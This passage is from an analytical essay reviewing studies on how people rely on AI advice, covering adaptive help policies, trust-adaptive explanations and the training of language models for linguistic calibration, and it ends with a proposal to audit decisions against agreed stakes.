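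The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help. They then applied Q-learning, a method that estimates from past data how much reward each action brings in each situation. A situation consisted of the topic of the question, whether the AI was right, how well the person had done so far, and whether the person enjoyed effortful thinking (their need for cognition). The reward was

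(1 − λ) × right answer now + λ × right answer on a later question without help.

Setting λ to 0 produced a policy for accuracy, and setting it to 1 produced a policy for learning.

In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy policy led to more right answers than always showing a recommendation and an explanation. In the second experiment, it also did better than always showing only an explanation or choosing the help at random. In the first, people with a high need for cognition were right 59% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the accuracy policy, while the AI was right 71.4% of the time.

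The policy did this mostly by withholding help when the AI was wrong. In those cases, it also often gave the button to people with a low need for cognition. They had pressed it only 21% of the time in the first round of data, compared with 52% for the others, so giving them the button was nearly the same as withholding help.

The policy could withhold bad advice because Buçinca and colleagues gave the algorithm the true correctness of each recommendation in place of the AI's uncertainty, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. With two options, if a recommendation is known to be wrong, the other option must be right, and the system could recommend that instead. The 75% is therefore weak evidence that people and AI complemented each other. If those participants had accepted all the correct recommendations and answered the remaining questions at their unaided accuracy of 59%, they would have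 reached about 88%.

The method could still work with realistic information. In the running example, a user who saw only the high-confidence advice and followed all of it would be right in 90% of cases, the same as a rational user who sees the label. Conveniently, this user needs no beliefs about when the AI fails, but there is a danger that the confidence label will stop working and the user will have no way of noticing.

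Learning was harder to improve. The learning policy never led to significantly more learning than the recommendation with an explanation. It beat the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition. In the second experiment's main comparison, no policy led to significantly more learning than another. However, a separate test found that people with a low need for cognition learned more when they always saw only an explanation than when they also saw a recommendation. They also followed the AI's mistakes more often with only an explanation, so a designer who aimed only to reduce over-reliance would have rejected the help that taught them more.

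### Support that adapts to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason used people's reported trust in an AI to decide how it should present its advice, then judged the result by people's behavior. Laypeople answered 30 science questions with two options each, and doctors diagnosed 30 patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Each time, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

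The correlation between these trust ratings and the switch rate on the next decision ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three versions of the task. The researchers averaged the decisions at each level of trust before calculating it, so the correlation for individual decisions would probably be much weaker. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

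Srinivasan and Thomason conclude that very high or low trust impairs people's judgment. The figures don't quite establish that, because the same pattern would appear if trust only made people more willing to switch, as it seemed to in the hotel-review experiment.

When trust was 4 or lower, the system added an explanation supporting the AI's answer. This reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and improved final accuracy in disagreements with the AI by 10% to 19%. When trust was above 8, the system gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved final accuracy in disagreements by 8% to 20%. Showing the same explanations regardless of trust helped less and sometimes did harm.

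The main measure was the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance in disagreements. In a two-option task, this equals 1 minus the discrimination score (RAIR + RSR − 1), so a lower sum means that people were better at telling right advice from wrong. In a final experiment, a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the advice on the science questions. At moments of very high or low trust, the adaptive version reduced the sum from 83.5% to 68.2%. The discrimination score therefore rose from 0.17 to 0.32, still far below the maximum of 1.

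The size of these effects is uncertain because the researchers assigned people to groups at random but then compared only moments when trust was very high or low. The explanations could have changed who reached those moments, so the moments compared may differ in more than the help people received.

The design also depends on asking people how much they trust the AI and telling them the right answer each time. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of right and wrong answers instead, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust, and none of the methods could reliably detect moments of high or low trust. The thresholds also do not depend on the AI's accuracy. Trust of 9 out of 10 may be reasonable when the AI is far better than its user, and a system that kept arguing against its own advice would then do harm. The researchers acknowledge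 this and suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual performance.

When trust was low, they also tried showing a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra work. This didn't help, but making people with high trust wait ten seconds before answering did reduce over-reliance. A designer who cares only about actions would reject the false message because it didn't work, while one who cares about beliefs would consider it wrong even if it had worked.

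### Training a model to inform its reader

Other researchers have changed the AI's answers so that people form better beliefs from reading them. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model as calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. With this definition, researchers can judge a paragraph containing many claims, some hedged and some not, by the probabilities its readers assign.

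They trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model, in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs in answer to the same request, and a stronger model merged them into one summary. The summary stated a claim confidently if it appeared in most of the paragraphs and gave it a low percentage if it was rare. They then trained the small model to write such summaries directly. In the second stage, a simulated reader used each new paragraph to forecast the answer to a trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer, which is a proper scoring rule. The reward is about −0.5 if the reader gives the right answer 60% and −4.6 if the reader gives it 1%, so the rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

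The trained model had a much smaller calibration error than the same model trained only to state correct facts, and it was at least as accurate. On trivia questions, this was true for both human and simulated readers. With simulated readers, the advantage carried over to science and biomedical questions and to short biographies, which the model had not been trained on. Its calibration error was comparable to GPT-4's, though GPT-4 got far more facts right. The model's stated confidence covered a wide range, so it wasn't just repeating its average accuracy.

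Band and colleagues would ideally have rewarded the model for the decisions people make after reading its text. They used forecasts instead because it is hard to trace what someone learned from a paragraph to a later decision and its result. They argue from decision theory that calibrated forecasts allow good decisions, but their experiments did not test this. They also told readers to ignore anything they already knew, so readers did not have to combine the AI's evidence with their own, a task Agarwal's radiologists found difficult.

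Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, pursue a similar aim with a reward closer to an action. One language model answers a trivia question, and a second one, playing the listener, accepts or rejects the answer. The researchers removed the answer itself from the text, so that the listener had to judge by how confident the rest sounded. They then trained the first model to prefer some outcomes to others, in this order:

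1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one (equally good).
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

In a test of the result on people, five annotators accepted or rejected the original model's answers to 100 questions and the trained model's answers to 100. The test excluded questions to which the annotators knew the answer.

| | Original model | Trained model |
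|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| Difference | 8 points | 40 points |

The annotators accepted almost as many right answers and about half as many wrong ones, which is a large gain in discrimination. Some of that gain probably came from the model declining to answer, since "I don't know" is unlikely to mislead an annotator. In the automated tests, the trained model gave no answer to about 25% of questions, up from 1% before training, and it also declined to answer several questions in the human test. This benefits users, but it is more like Buçinca and colleagues' policy of withholding bad advice than like teaching people to judge advice. Five annotators are also too few to show how most people would respond.

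Band and colleagues' reward doesn't specify what a reader should do with a 60% chance. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built a view of the stakes into theirs by ranking a false acceptance as the worst outcome, and they acknowledge that this may not suit every application. The only response from the listener that affects their reward is whether the listener accepts the answer. Suppose accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one is worth 1, rejecting a right answer 0 and accepting a wrong one −1. A model with a chance *p* of being right then earns 2*p* − 1 on average if it sounds convincing and 1 − *p* if it doesn't, so it should sound convincing whenever *p* is above two thirds. It gains nothing by distinguishing 70% from 99%, although a doctor deciding on surgery would want to know which it was.

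### Calibrate the case, audit the payoff

These results suggest that it is better to teach people accurate beliefs about individual cases than to teach them actions, but better to check their actions than their beliefs. People can apply beliefs about individual cases to new mixtures of cases and to different stakes. Their actions still need checking because people may hold accurate beliefs and decide badly.

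If the target is the user's belief, the system should show how likely its advice is to be right on this case. If it knows the user's first answer, it should also show how likely the advice is to be right given that the user disagrees. In the running example, it would show 92% or 14% for a given disagreement, rather than 80% for every case. The user then decides whether to follow the advice.

To check the action, an auditor adds up the harm from people's mistakes, using stakes the organisation agreed on beforehand. The next table does this for the 76 disagreements, again assuming the AI always recommends a recall and the doctor would otherwise send the patient home. The patient has cancer in 48 of these cases.

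| Way of deciding | Cost if both mistakes count 1 | Cost if a missed cancer counts 10 |
|---|---|---|
| User in the running example | 19 | 127 |
| Follows only high-confidence advice | 8 | 44 |
| Follows the AI in 80% of disagreements, at random | 32 | 118 |
| Always follows the AI | 28 | 28 |

If both mistakes are equally bad, the user in the running example does better than either of the two users from the start of this comparison, and someone who relies on the confidence label does best. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as the other mistake, the best policy is to follow the AI every time, and the user in the running example does worse than someone who follows it at random. RAIR and RSR are the same in both columns, so a manager who looked only at those scores could not tell that this user's 12 missed cancers had become the clinic's worst mistakes.

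The audit measures the loss from a doctor's decisions, and a small sample of the doctor's stated beliefs can then help explain it. A recall is worthwhile only when the chance of cancer is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A doctor who puts the chance at 5% in cases where it is really 92%, and so doesn't recall the patient, is acting consistently on a false belief, and better information about the AI might help. If the doctor says 92% and still sends the patient home, more information won't help. They may weigh the mistakes differently from the organisation, be reluctant to give up a first answer, or be too busy to arrange the recall, and each of these needs a different remedy.

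This approach still needs someone to set the stakes, and the doctors may reasonably object to the result. Like any check on calibration, it also needs the right answers. If those take years to arrive, an auditor can check in the meantime whether people's actions fit their stated probabilities and the agreed stakes, though someone could pass that check with consistently wrong beliefs. The auditor may also find that people can't improve on the AI at all, in which case calibrating their beliefs won't lead to better decisions than letting the AI decide.
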